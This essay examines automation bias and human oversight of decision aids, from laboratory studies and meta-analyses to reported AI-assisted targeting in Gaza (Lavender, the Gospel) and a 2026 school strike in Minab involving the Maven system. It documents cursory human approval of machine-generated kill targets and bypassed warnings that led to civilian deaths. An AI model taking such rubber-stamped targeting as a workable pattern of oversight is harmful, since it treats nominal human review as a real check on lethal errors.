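*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and Clingo, 2024), the best-known recent targeting study, reports two simulations of drone strikes in which the time limit did not vary. The simulations had 558 participants in all, according to the Houston Herald. Participants briefly saw eight photographs marked friend or foe, then had to decide quickly whether to kill each target. A robot gave a second opinion, which was in fact random. According to UC Merced, Holbrook's university, first choices were right about 70% of the time and final choices about 50%.

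Someone who is right 70% of the time would drop to 50% by always following a coin toss. A fall that large would mean almost complete deference, yet The Engineer's *Study shows alarming level of trust in AI* reports that the advice influenced two-thirds of participants. The rounded figures show the direction of the effect better than its size. Participants knew that the robot could be wrong, but not that its advice was worthless. An adviser who is sometimes wrong is usually still better than chance, so it was reasonable for people unsure of what they had just seen to defer to some extent.

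These aids recommended a decision, but others only give information, such as an aircraft's speed. Time pressure should matter more for recommendations, because a hurried person can adopt a recommendation as it stands but still has to interpret a speed. Salatino and colleagues cite a 2007 experiment by Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman on a simulated command task as evidence that an aid's effects depend on how much of the job it does.

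The two kinds are not always easy to tell apart in practice. *Automated decision aids* (Loft, 2023) used a computational model to estimate how far people in an air traffic control task treated an aid as an adviser and how far they let it trigger their response. The label on the Tornado was formally information, but under the crew's rules of engagement it worked like a recommendation to fire.

### From the laboratory to a real console

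Professional pilots, like students, make these errors. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots fly simulated trips in which the automation sometimes failed. Trying to make some of the pilots feel accountable for their performance had no significant effect, but those who said they already felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. Some pilots also "remembered" seeing evidence that had not been there, much as the Vincennes crew later recalled speeds that did not appear in the ship's recordings.

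A second person may not help either. In another experiment with the simulated aircraft, Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. The pairs made as many errors, but the second student also had multiplication problems to do, so a partner with no other task might do better. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction made no difference, and telling students that they must check the aid had no clear effect. Explaining how people come to over-rely on such aids reduced the number of wrong instructions students followed from 3.84 out of six to 2.59, but not the number of events they missed.

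Experiments cannot reproduce the fear of being hit by a missile or of killing an airliner's passengers, but some have raised the stakes in smaller ways, with mixed results. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people with money at stake were more likely to override the AI and more accurate when they had its advice. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people facing higher stakes took longer but tended to defer more to wrong advice. Higher stakes may make people think harder without helping them tell whether the machine is right.

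Experimenters also need machine errors to be frequent enough to measure how people respond. Skitka's aid gave six wrong instructions in 100 events, the luggage aid was wrong 15% of the time, and the recommendations from Holbrook's robot were guesses. Frequent errors give people a reason to stay suspicious, and they lose that reason after long reliable use. Real operators may therefore catch a smaller share of errors than these students did, but they also have fewer errors to catch. Skitka's students followed about four wrong instructions per 100 events. An operator who followed every error of a machine that is wrong once in 10,000 decisions would take one wrong action in 10,000.

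But where real threats are as rare as they were for Patriot in Iraq, most of a machine's alarms can be false even if the machine is rarely wrong overall. An operator who judges only the alarms may then get worse advice than Holbrook's guessing robot gave.

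## Experiments on how people come to trust imperfect machines

Participants in these experiments used unfamiliar machines for only a short time. A driver or a missile crew may use a machine for months before it makes a serious mistake, and by then they have formed their own view of how good it is. Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, tried Autopilot in a Model X in the weeks before the first fatal US crash involving the system. According to Kahn and colleagues, it worked so well that he drove past exits while "immersed in emails or calls", which he admitted was "not a recommended use".

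### Calibration, resolution and specificity

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that a person or machine will help someone achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is a behavior, and it does not always follow from trust. For example, some participants in the missile-planning experiment thought the program was worth using but felt too rushed to use it.

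Calibration is the match between people's trust in a machine and what the machine can do. It fails when they trust the machine too much or too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty showed what Lee and See call overtrust when the navigation system malfunctioned and they let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills showed distrust when they rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

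Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes a better machine from a worse one. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) provides data that can illustrate it. The researchers showed 577 American adults a generative AI tool's attempts to draw ten diagrams from written prompts, and arranged for one, three or five of them to fail. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. A bid of 25 cents breaks even if the tool succeeds half the time.

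| Successes seen | Average bid | Success rate at which the bid breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 9 out of 10 | 27 cents | 54% |
| 7 out of 10 | 24 cents | 48% |
| 5 out of 10 | 21 cents | 42% |

The success rate people saw fell by 40 percentage points from the best tool to the worst, but the rate implied by their bids fell by only 12. The low bids are not clear evidence of distrust, because participants had to write their own prompts for the new diagrams and some may have bid low to avoid losing money. Still, people who had seen very different tools bid nearly the same amounts.

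Trust is specific if it reflects differences between a machine's functions and changes in its performance over time. A driver's trust lacks functional specificity if they trust Autopilot to notice a white trailer against a bright sky as much as they trust it to stay in lane. Kahn and colleagues cite a study in which drivers who first used a more capable automated system went on to trust other systems just as much. Trust can also be right on average but wrong at a critical moment. The watch on the Gettysburg lacked temporal specificity because they trusted their IFF according to its usual record on a night when it was failing.

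### After people see a machine fail

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley named two behaviours that result from misplaced trust. They called relying on automation too much "misuse" and neglecting automation that would help "disuse". They also called it "abuse" when designers and managers automate a job without due regard for how well people will then perform.

Parasuraman and Riley write that false alarms commonly cause disuse, meaning the underuse of automation, and that they often occur because whoever set the alarm's sensitivity ignored the base rate of the hazard. Air Inter's decision not to install ground proximity warnings, after trials with many false alarms, was arguably a case of disuse by a whole airline.

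Dzindolet and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, asked students at Cameron University whether slides of the terrain around Fort Sill, an Army post, showed a camouflaged soldier. A computer aid gave its own answer. The students trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted it even when it was reliable, unless the experimenters had explained why it might err. The explanation made students trust and rely on the aid more, even when that was unwarranted.

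Lee and See's theory suggests why. It lists three grounds for trust: how a machine has performed, how it works and what its designers built it to do. Trust based on only one of these is fragile. Students who knew only the aid's results had no other reason to trust it when those results were bad. Students who were also told how it worked did have another reason, so their trust was less fragile, though no more accurate.

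People may also penalise mistakes without allowing much for the task's difficulty. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), participants rated an AI that looks for people in images for driverless trains. They gave it around 95 when it found everyone, but only about 70 when it missed people who were barely visible. Difficulty affected the ratings somewhat, but not enough to explain the drop. Anthis and colleagues expected failures on easy diagrams to put people off more than failures on hard ones, because they are more surprising, but the average bids were 23 and 25 cents, a difference that could be due to chance.

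### How bad an aid must be before it does harm

In 2007 Wickens and Dixon published a synthesis of experiments on diagnostic aids that are sometimes wrong. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* cites it for the finding that people depend less on an aid as its reliability falls, but may keep depending on it below about 75% reliability, even though they would perform the task better if they ignored it.

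Monfort (2017), in *Performance, trust, and workload in an automation-aided visual search task*, puts the threshold at 70% and warns that it is an average over very different studies. Another reason not to treat either number as a rule is that whether an aid helps depends on how well people do without it. An aid that is right 70% of the time may help a novice but hinder an expert.

People also make too little use of good aids. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, participants decided whether a signal was present, with help from an aid that also reported how certain it was. Given its sensitivity, the aid would be right about 93% of the time if it made misses and false alarms equally often. Even so, people working with it did poorly, and combined its answers with their own much less efficiently than two people working together did. Relying too much on poor aids and too little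 on good ones is what we would expect from people whose trust has poor resolution.

### People and AI compared with either alone

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences using Hedges' *g*, roughly the difference between two averages divided by how much individual results vary. A *g* of 0.5 counts as medium.

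People working with AI did better than people working alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.23). The second result depended strongly on which was better. When people outperformed the AI, the combination did better than either alone (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54).

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study that used the same design for different tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. People classifying pictures of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the machine. The bird result also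 shows that an aid near the supposed danger threshold can help people who are better at the task than it is.

In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, so the results bear directly on human approval. They suggest that letting a person make the final decision usually lowers average accuracy once the AI is better at the task. But organisations often keep a supervisor to prevent a rare disaster. Average accuracy is a poor measure of how well a supervisor does that, and one who lowers it by a few points could still be worth having.

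Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI with 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53), but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.35). This shortfall looks larger than in 2024, but the margins of error overlap, and only 171 of the results included the AI working alone.

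The newer analysis also found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task. People improved more, compared with working alone, when the AI gave explanations, whereas the 2024 analysis had found that explanations made no significant difference. These are correlations across very different experiments, so they don't show that dividing the task or adding explanations causes better work.

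AI agents searched for the papers, screened them and extracted the numbers. Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each stage and had an agent from another model family check a further sample. They call their own checks a sanity check, which is fair because even if they had found no mistakes in 30 papers, the true error rate could have been nearly 10%.

### Steady machines and divided attention

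The experiments so far mostly concern how people use an answer they are given, rather than complacency. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft for four 30-minute sessions. The participants kept the aircraft on target and managed its fuel by hand, while an automatic routine watched for malfunctions. They were supposed to catch any malfunctions it missed.

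For some participants, the automated routine caught a constant share of the malfunctions, either low or high. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant routine were much worse than the others at catching what it missed. When monitoring was their only task, participants caught failures very efficiently with either kind of routine.

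How steadily the automation performed therefore seems to have mattered, as well as how well it performed. The steady condition included a routine that missed a lot and so needed close watching. People may be more likely to keep checking a machine whose performance keeps changing. The results also suggest that boredom alone did not make people stop watching. They had other work, and gave it the attention that the automation seemed not to need.

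Choosing more suspicious operators might not help. In another 1993 experiment, described by Lee and See, Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman used a questionnaire to measure people's general tendency to trust automation. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, people who scored high for "complacency" caught 53.4% of the failures, while those who scored low caught 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a machine can do, though they say this needs more research.

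### Rare errors are harder to find

A better machine makes fewer errors, and people are bad at finding things that rarely appear. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that in a 2005 visual search experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of the targets when half the trials contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

People also miss rare targets more often outside the laboratory. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 cases of breast cancer and 50 normal cases to a hospital's screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancers stayed rare. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers in this ordinary work than six radiologists did when they later reviewed all 100 cases together, half of them cancers. Players of a mobile game about baggage screening found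 92% of the banned items that appeared in more than 1% of bags, but only 27% of those that appeared in less than 0.15%, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, describe several possible reasons why people are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare. People may stop searching sooner, need more evidence before they call something a target, or be less likely to look towards things that share the target's features.

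A supervisor who reviews a machine's output is also looking for something rare, although none of these searchers was checking a machine. If Wolfe's miss rates applied, a supervisor reviewing 10,000 outputs would miss 350 of 5,000 errors from a machine that was wrong half the time, and 30 of 100 errors from one that was wrong 1% of the time. Fewer errors would get through with the more accurate machine, but a manager who assumed that the supervisor would still miss only 7% would expect seven, rather than 30.

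Adding reviewers can increase the share of targets missed. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), a study of people who label data for AI systems, one group missed more than half of the targets when 10% of the items were targets. Combining more people's judgements then raised the miss rate. If each person independently misses 60% of the targets, a majority vote of nine people will miss 73%.

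### When skipping the check pays

Even a reviewer who could find an error may have good reason not to look for it. Let *p* be the chance that the machine is wrong, *d* the chance that a check finds the error, *L* the loss the reviewer feels if it gets through, and *c* the cost of checking. The reviewer gains from a check only if

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Suppose the machine is wrong once in 1,000 decisions and a check finds half its errors. A check takes the reviewer 60 seconds, and an error that gets through takes 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours, to fix. On average, a check saves 0.001 × 0.5 × 100,000 = 50 seconds of rework. That is less than the 60 seconds it takes, so the reviewer saves time by skipping it.

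Suppose each error also wastes ten times as much of other people's time as of the reviewer's. A check then saves those people 500 seconds on average, which is well worth a minute's work. The reviewer still skips it because the 500 seconds saved are other people's.

With these numbers, checking is worthwhile for the reviewer only if the machine is wrong more than about once in 833 cases. The table shows what happens as the error rate falls below that level.

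| How often the machine is wrong | Reviewer's average saving from a check | Does the reviewer check? | Errors that get through, per million outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | 100 seconds | Yes | 1,000 |
| 1 in 800 | 62.5 seconds | Yes | 625 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50 seconds | No | 1,000 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 25 seconds | No | 500 |

When the machine improves from one error in 800 decisions to one in 1,000, more errors get through because the reviewer stops checking. With a reviewer, the worse machine let through one error in 1,600 decisions, so an unchecked machine has to err less often than that to do better.

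Real reviewers don't do this calculation, and they probably check less and less rather than stopping at a particular error rate. As errors become rarer, reviewers are also less likely to find the ones that remain, so *d* falls along with *p*. A tight time limit can lower *d* further. Raising *L* may help, but only to a limited extent. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people got better at finding rare targets when those targets earned a larger reward, but that rarity affected their searching more than reward did.

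The formula also leaves out one benefit of checking, which is finding out what *p* is. A reviewer who has stopped checking will not notice if the machine gets worse.

### Whether deference is a bias

Describing people's reliance on a machine as "automation bias" or "complacency" is a criticism, so it requires a standard for how much reliance would have been right. A reviewer who accepts everything from a machine that is wrong once in 1,000 times will accept every one of its errors, and would look completely gullible in an experiment that counted only those errors. But in the example above, accepting everything is the right choice for the reviewer. Deferring more would also have improved people's average accuracy at spotting fake hotel reviews. On this view, much of what researchers call bias is a sensible use of limited time.

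This does not excuse every case. Skitka's students had gauges they knew were reliable, and reading a gauge takes little time, so it is hard to justify following instructions that the gauges contradicted. People who keep depending on an aid that makes them worse at a task are also relying on it too much, even if they care only about accuracy.

Often, though, whether skipping a check is a mistake depends on whose losses count. A reviewer who skips a 60-second check for a net saving of 50 seconds has judged the machine correctly, and training in scepticism would not change that calculation. But other people bear ten-elevenths of the loss, and they would want the reviewer to check.

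## Approval of AI-generated targets in Gaza

Israeli intelligence officers have described a case in which almost all the harm from skipping a check fell on other people. After the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, in which militants killed about 1,200 people in Israel and abducted 240, Israel began bombing the Gaza Strip. The officers say they spent about 20 seconds on each suspected militant picked out by software before approving a strike. The Israeli military denies that it chooses targets this way.

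The account comes from *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and its Israeli sister publication Local Call. Yuval Abraham interviewed six intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with the software. All six are anonymous, and the article identifies some by a letter.

### What Lavender and the Gospel do

According to Abraham, Lavender rated almost every one of Gaza's 2.3 million residents from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or of Islamic Jihad, a separate militant group. The military trained it on data about known militants, and it searched for similar patterns in everyone else's data. Anyone who scored above a threshold became a potential target.

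Three people familiar with the system also described the scores to the Washington Post, according to a summary in The Jerusalem Post. They said a person's score could rise if they were in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, or if they often changed their address or phone number.

The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposes buildings and other physical sites as targets. +972 Magazine's earlier investigation, *‘A mass assassination factory’*, quotes Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, on how AI sped up the search for targets. He said the military had sometimes found 50 targets a year in Gaza in the past, but during the fighting of 2021 "the machine produced 100 targets in one day". The two systems overlap because the Gospel draws on estimates from other programs.

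### Twenty seconds for each person

Abraham's sources said that in earlier wars the army bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders. An officer had to cross-check the evidence against the person, find the house and establish when the person was in it. After 7 October the army allowed such strikes on every member of Hamas's armed wing, which made the list far too long for officers to investigate each person this way.

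Lavender was at first used only as an aid. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of its choices by hand and judged 90% of them correct. The army then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without looking at the underlying intelligence or asking why the system had marked someone. At its peak, Lavender marked about 37,000 people.

For suspected junior militants, the sources said, the officer's only remaining identity check was to make sure that the target was a man, because the armed wings have no women in their ranks. A senior officer called B. did this by listening to the person's voice. He spent about 20 seconds on each target, handled dozens a day and felt he had "zero added value as a human". If the target was a man, B. could approve the strike, subject to a limit on expected civilian deaths.

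At 20 seconds each, one person could approve all 37,000 people in about 206 hours, or roughly five weeks of work. This total is rough because the 20 seconds is one officer's estimate of his own work. If 10% of the marks were wrong, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. That figure is not a count of deaths, because the army did not attack everyone Lavender marked, and many of those it killed were relatives and neighbours whom nobody had marked.

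The 3,700 figure may also be too low. The 10% error rate comes from a sample taken at one time, and B. said that on days when targets ran short, the army attacked people with lower scores. At times the list included police officers and civil defence workers. According to +972 Magazine, Israel estimated that Hamas had about 30,000 members in Gaza. Even if Lavender's list of 37,000 people had included all of them, about 7,000 (19%) would not have been Hamas members. Some of the 7,000 would have been members of Islamic Jihad, but the gap is another reason to doubt that the error rate stayed at 10%.

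Wrongly marking 3,700 people in a population of 2.3 million amounts to roughly one mistake per 600 residents. Such mistakes are rare, but they make up a sizeable share of the list because the base rate is low, as with Patriot in Iraq.

### What a voice can show

Hearing a man's voice is very weak evidence that the speaker is a militant, because about half of all civilians are male. If half of the 3,700 wrongly marked people were women, checking for a male voice would remove those 1,850 women and leave 1,850 men. If all 3,700 were men, it would remove nobody.

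B.'s description of the errors suggests that the second case is closer to the truth. He said most mistakes happened when a militant had given his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man. The officer then heard a male voice, as expected, and approved the bombing of the wrong man's home. The system had marked other people because they shared a militant's name and nickname, or because their jobs gave them similar communication patterns. To catch such errors, an officer would have had to find out who was using the phone and read the intelligence behind the score.

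Unlike the IFF query in the Tornado case, the voice check added new evidence, but only about the target's sex, not about whether the target was a militant. Once the officer knew that the target was a man, nothing else in the check could have stopped the approval, so for men the check was rubber-stamping in the strict sense.

Abraham reports that the army had also weakened the later checks. A program called "Where's Daddy?" alerted officers when a marked person entered his home, but hours could pass before the strike. One source described a target who was at home at eight in the evening. By the time the air force bombed the building at three in the morning, he had moved elsewhere with his family, and two other families with children were inside.

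Software also estimated how many civilians a strike would kill. It took the number of people who had lived in the house before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood that had supposedly fled. If half were thought to have left, the software counted five people in a house where ten had lived. In earlier operations the army had watched houses to see who was there, but it now skipped this to save time.

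For junior targets, the army also dropped the usual assessment after a strike, in which intelligence staff listened to relatives' phone calls to learn who had died. Officers therefore often did not know whether they had killed the target, let alone whether he had been a militant, and the army lost one of its best ways to detect a change in Lavender's error rate.

### The Israeli military's reply

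The military told Abraham that it had no such kill list and did not use AI to incriminate people. It called the systems "auxiliary tools" and said that an analyst must independently verify that each target is lawful. It said it assessed the military advantage and expected civilian harm of each strike individually, and did not attack when the harm would be excessive. In another reply, quoted in the AI Incident Database, it said it "outright rejects" the claim that it had any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

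The Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2024) published a longer answer that June and last updated it in October 2026. The IDF describes Lavender as a general-purpose database that organises and cross-references existing intelligence about members of armed groups. It says Lavender is not a list of confirmed militants whom the military may attack, and that an entry alone is never enough to make someone a target.

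The IDF also sets out the procedure its officers must follow. A trained analyst examines the intelligence and identifies a target, an authorised intelligence officer approves the identification, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. The rules require the commander to assess each strike individually rather than approve attacks on a whole category of targets. The IDF says the tools make mistakes less likely and do not replace the analyst. It describes claims that the tools choose targets autonomously, or that the military has used them in breach of international law, as "completely false".

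Part of the IDF's account is compatible with what the officers said. They did not claim that Lavender ordered strikes by itself, and when an officer listened to a voice for 20 seconds before approving a target, a human was still making the approval. Elliott (2024), in *Expedient or Reckless?*, quotes Israeli academics who also describe the tools as a preliminary step before further checks. But the IDF and the officers disagree about whether those checks took place. The IDF says an analyst must examine every target independently, while the officers say the army told them they did not have to.

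The IDF's statement describes the army's rules, while the officers described what they did in the first weeks of the war, so both accounts could be accurate if the army set its rules aside. The statement does not address the most specific allegations, which concern the 20 seconds and the voice check.

### What other evidence supports

The evidence that Lavender scored people is fairly strong. It includes the Washington Post's sources and a recording, obtained by Abraham, of a 2023 lecture in which the head of a military AI centre described a machine that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," the officer said, adding that people make the final decisions. The lecture did not name Lavender, but the system it described does more than cross-reference files in a database, because it ranks people and applies a threshold.

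The evidence for the quick approvals is weaker. The Washington Post found that senior officers had argued over whether the machines' recommendations received enough scrutiny, which suggests concern within the military but doesn't show how long anyone spent on a target. An Israeli intelligence official told the newspaper that an analyst vetted the recommendations before a senior officer added them to the list of targets.

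Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four of the Israeli military's digital tools relied on faulty data and inexact approximations, but it could not document when and where the military used them, or how far the military combined them with other intelligence. In *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, the British defence think tank RUSI says that the evidence points to a concern with speed over accuracy, but that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims without access to the systems.

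According to an analysis discussed in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak, Lavender violates international humanitarian law. Legal analysis can't establish how long officers spent on each person, so the six officers remain the main source on that.

### What the commanders had chosen

Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, discusses Lavender alongside cases of automation bias and writes that overreliance on AI may have led to civilian deaths in Gaza. Twenty seconds is too short to examine the evidence against a person, but the officers' own account does not fit well with the idea that a fast machine overwhelmed them. No missile was about to hit them, and Lavender did not set a deadline. Someone who approves 50 targets a day at 20 seconds each spends about 17 minutes on the task.

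Thorough checks would have slowed the bombing considerably. If a proper check took an hour, a hypothetical figure, a hundred analysts working ten hours a day would need 37 days to check 37,000 people. The military's target-finding division had hundreds of staff, according to Kochavi, although they had other work. The army could have checked far more carefully if it had accepted fewer strikes.

The officers described constant pressure from commanders for more strikes, rather than a fixed daily quota. B. recalled superiors shouting "Bring us more targets", and a member of the target-finding division told +972 Magazine that "we are judged according to how many targets we manage to generate".

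Commanders also decided how many civilians a strike could kill. Two sources said the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant in the first weeks, though it had previously allowed none. When the target was a senior commander, it sometimes allowed more than 100. The limit for junior targets changed over time, and B. said that when it fell to five, attacking became "really difficult", because officers could not bomb a house with the whole family at home. The limit did stop strikes, but commanders could raise or lower it as they liked.

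On this reading, the officers were following a policy when they approved targets quickly. They knew about the 10% error rate, and so did the people who told them to go ahead. One source who defended the practice said it was not worth an analyst's time to verify a junior militant, and that in war one had to accept the mistakes. A reviewer who skips a check to save a minute reasons the same way. B. also put more trust in the statistics than in a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Teaching these officers about automation bias would have changed little, since they already expected the machine to be wrong about one person in ten.

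One officer said he had added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had dropped. Commanders may have trusted Lavender too much if they assumed that the result of a single sample would still hold after the threshold changed.

Later reporting by +972 traces the pressure to the government. According to a summary by Anadolu Agency (2026), the head of the military told ministers two days into the war that his forces had hit 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000. When told that these were the approved targets, he reportedly said he did not care about targets and wanted the buildings flattened. *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026) argues that AI then made mass bombing look like thousands of separate, legally defensible decisions. If so, the approvals were useful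 to the army even though they caught few errors, because they put a human decision on record for each strike.

Abraham reported that by April 2024 the army had stopped generating large numbers of junior targets to bomb in their homes. He attributed this partly to American pressure. The home-tracking programs had also become less useful, because most homes in Gaza were damaged or destroyed and almost everyone had fled. One officer said the army was saving bombs for a possible war with Hezbollah in Lebanon.

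## The strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, at least one American missile hit a primary school in the southern city of Minab, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. The building had once been part of a base of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces, and American targeting data still classed it as military. According to CNN, commanders went ahead to save time despite warnings that intelligence on their Iranian targets was years out of date. The United States used AI heavily in planning the campaign, but people close to the case disagree about whether AI contributed to this strike.

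### The morning of the strike

The Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* pieces together the morning from videos, satellite images and interviews. It was a Saturday, a school day in Iran. Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 a.m., and staff at the Shajareh Tayyebeh school called parents to collect their children. One father picked up his son and offered a lift to two young relatives, who said their own father was on his way. He heard the explosions ten minutes after leaving.

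The missiles hit at least five buildings in the compound that the school shared with the base. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* describes satellite images showing at least six precise strikes inside the base and a seventh directly on the school. This pattern suggests that the missile that hit the school was aimed at it. The Washington Post reported that the school was on an American target list, according to Newser. KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* reports that preliminary findings pointed to a Tomahawk, an American cruise missile. The Associated Press could not establish how many missiles hit the school.

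The death counts differ. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died, according to Cohen's CNN article *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. The Associated Press gives 168 as the state media's total for everyone killed. Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian harm, puts the total between 157 and 168. It has identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children aged 13 or younger and 26 school staff. Airwars's count fits the Associated Press's figure better, because 168 children would be 45 more than Airwars has identified.

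### How the school stayed on the target list

The building had changed use at least ten years before the strike, and some of the evidence was public.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2013 | Satellite images show the building as part of the base |
| By 2016 | A fence separates it from the base, and it has its own entrance |
| By 2017 | An outdoor play area is visible on Google Earth |
| 2019 | An American analyst records that the site has changed |
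| 28 February 2026 | The missile hits the school |

The analyst's record never reached the people choosing targets. According to a Los Angeles Times report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, this was because the analyst had entered the change in a digital intelligence tool with no link to the official target database. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) runs that database, which dates from the 1980s and still depends largely on people typing in updates. A more automated replacement is years behind schedule. Analysts reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the entry.

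The New York Times reported that the imagery used was seven years old. If so, its age does not fully explain the mistake, because the fence and the separate entrance had already been visible for about three years when it was taken. Someone still had to notice the change, and Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, points out that reviewers had little reason to doubt the old classification unless they compared newer pictures with older ones. An internet search might also have revealed the school, since Reuters found it in Iranian business listings.

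Two other safeguards could have caught the error. The Pentagon keeps "no-strike lists" of schools, hospitals and other protected sites. Wes Bryant, who worked in its office for preventing civilian harm, told the Associated Press that colleagues knew the list was out of date. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then cut the office, which ended its work updating the list. Bryant lost his job in those cuts, according to ProPublica, so he may not be a neutral witness, but the school's presence among the targets is consistent with his account.

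The other safeguard was target vetting, an optional step in which staff check the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Central Command, which ran the war, reviewed its targets beforehand, but it is unclear whether it carried out this vetting.

### The warnings that commanders bypassed

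On 7 July CNN reported that senior officers had received warnings before the war about outdated intelligence. According to Common Dreams, three sources told CNN of warnings that the information behind the target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) explains that the alerts were built into the Pentagon's platform for developing targets, and Harici describes them as automated. Commanders approved the target lists anyway. Two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", to avoid delaying the lists at the start of the war, and that this directly contributed to the strike on the school.

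CNN's account rests on three anonymous sources, and the Pentagon has published nothing that confirms or refutes it. Another American official told Cohen that the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. This is compatible with CNN's account, because the warnings would have been a last chance to catch a mistake that others had made long before.

The warnings were about the age of the information and did not identify the building as a school, so somebody would still have had to check. A check would probably have shown that it was a school, given the fence, the business listings and the analyst's note.

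A warning about old data is easy to dismiss if it appears on many targets. As a made-up example, suppose that 500 of 1,000 targets carried the warning and that one of those 500 sites had become a school. A commander who ignored every warning would attack a military site 499 times and a school once. After seeing a few dozen of these warnings turn out to be harmless, the commander could easily come to treat them as routine.

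Checking seems to have been feasible on the same numbers, since 50 analysts spending an hour on each target could have re-vetted all 500 in ten hours. The New Arab reported that analysts could not update everything before the attack began, but commanders could have left the unchecked buildings for later. A building does not move, although the people and equipment inside it may. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide and believed that a missile was coming at them. Commanders faced no comparable pressure to hit this building on the first morning.

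### What the Maven Smart System does

Maven is the Pentagon's main software for planning strikes. It began as Project Maven, a program to find people and vehicles in drone video. Google worked on it until 2018, when employees protested, and the software company Palantir then took over. The current version, the Maven Smart System, combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence, and lets staff plan a strike by clicking and dragging. According to Albergotti, it can suggest targets and help staff rank them and choose munitions. Language models, including Anthropic's Claude, scan and summarise documents for it.

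Maven is therefore a decision-support system, but it has changed how many decisions people can make. The United States reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, which Just Security calls a tenfold increase on what the military could process before Maven. That average of one target every 86 seconds can't be compared with the 20 seconds that an Israeli officer spent on each person Lavender had marked, because many people worked on the American list at once and some of the targets had been on file for years.

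The Pentagon presented the speed as a success. In testimony to Congress in May, its AI chief, Stanley (2026), said the campaign was validating the department's approach to AI. The number of users had risen fourfold and daily AI data consumption eightfold, and targeting now took less time to coordinate.

### The dispute over AI's part

Many people blamed AI within days of the strike. In March, Albergotti's sources told Semafor that the people who had compiled the target lists and studied the satellite photographs were at fault. They said the base was a fixed target that the military had chosen in advance, whereas AI mostly helped to find unknown or moving targets. Albergotti adds that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake because it can take in far more information than human analysts. The Washington Post's (2026) sources also attributed the strike to an intelligence error on the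 target list.

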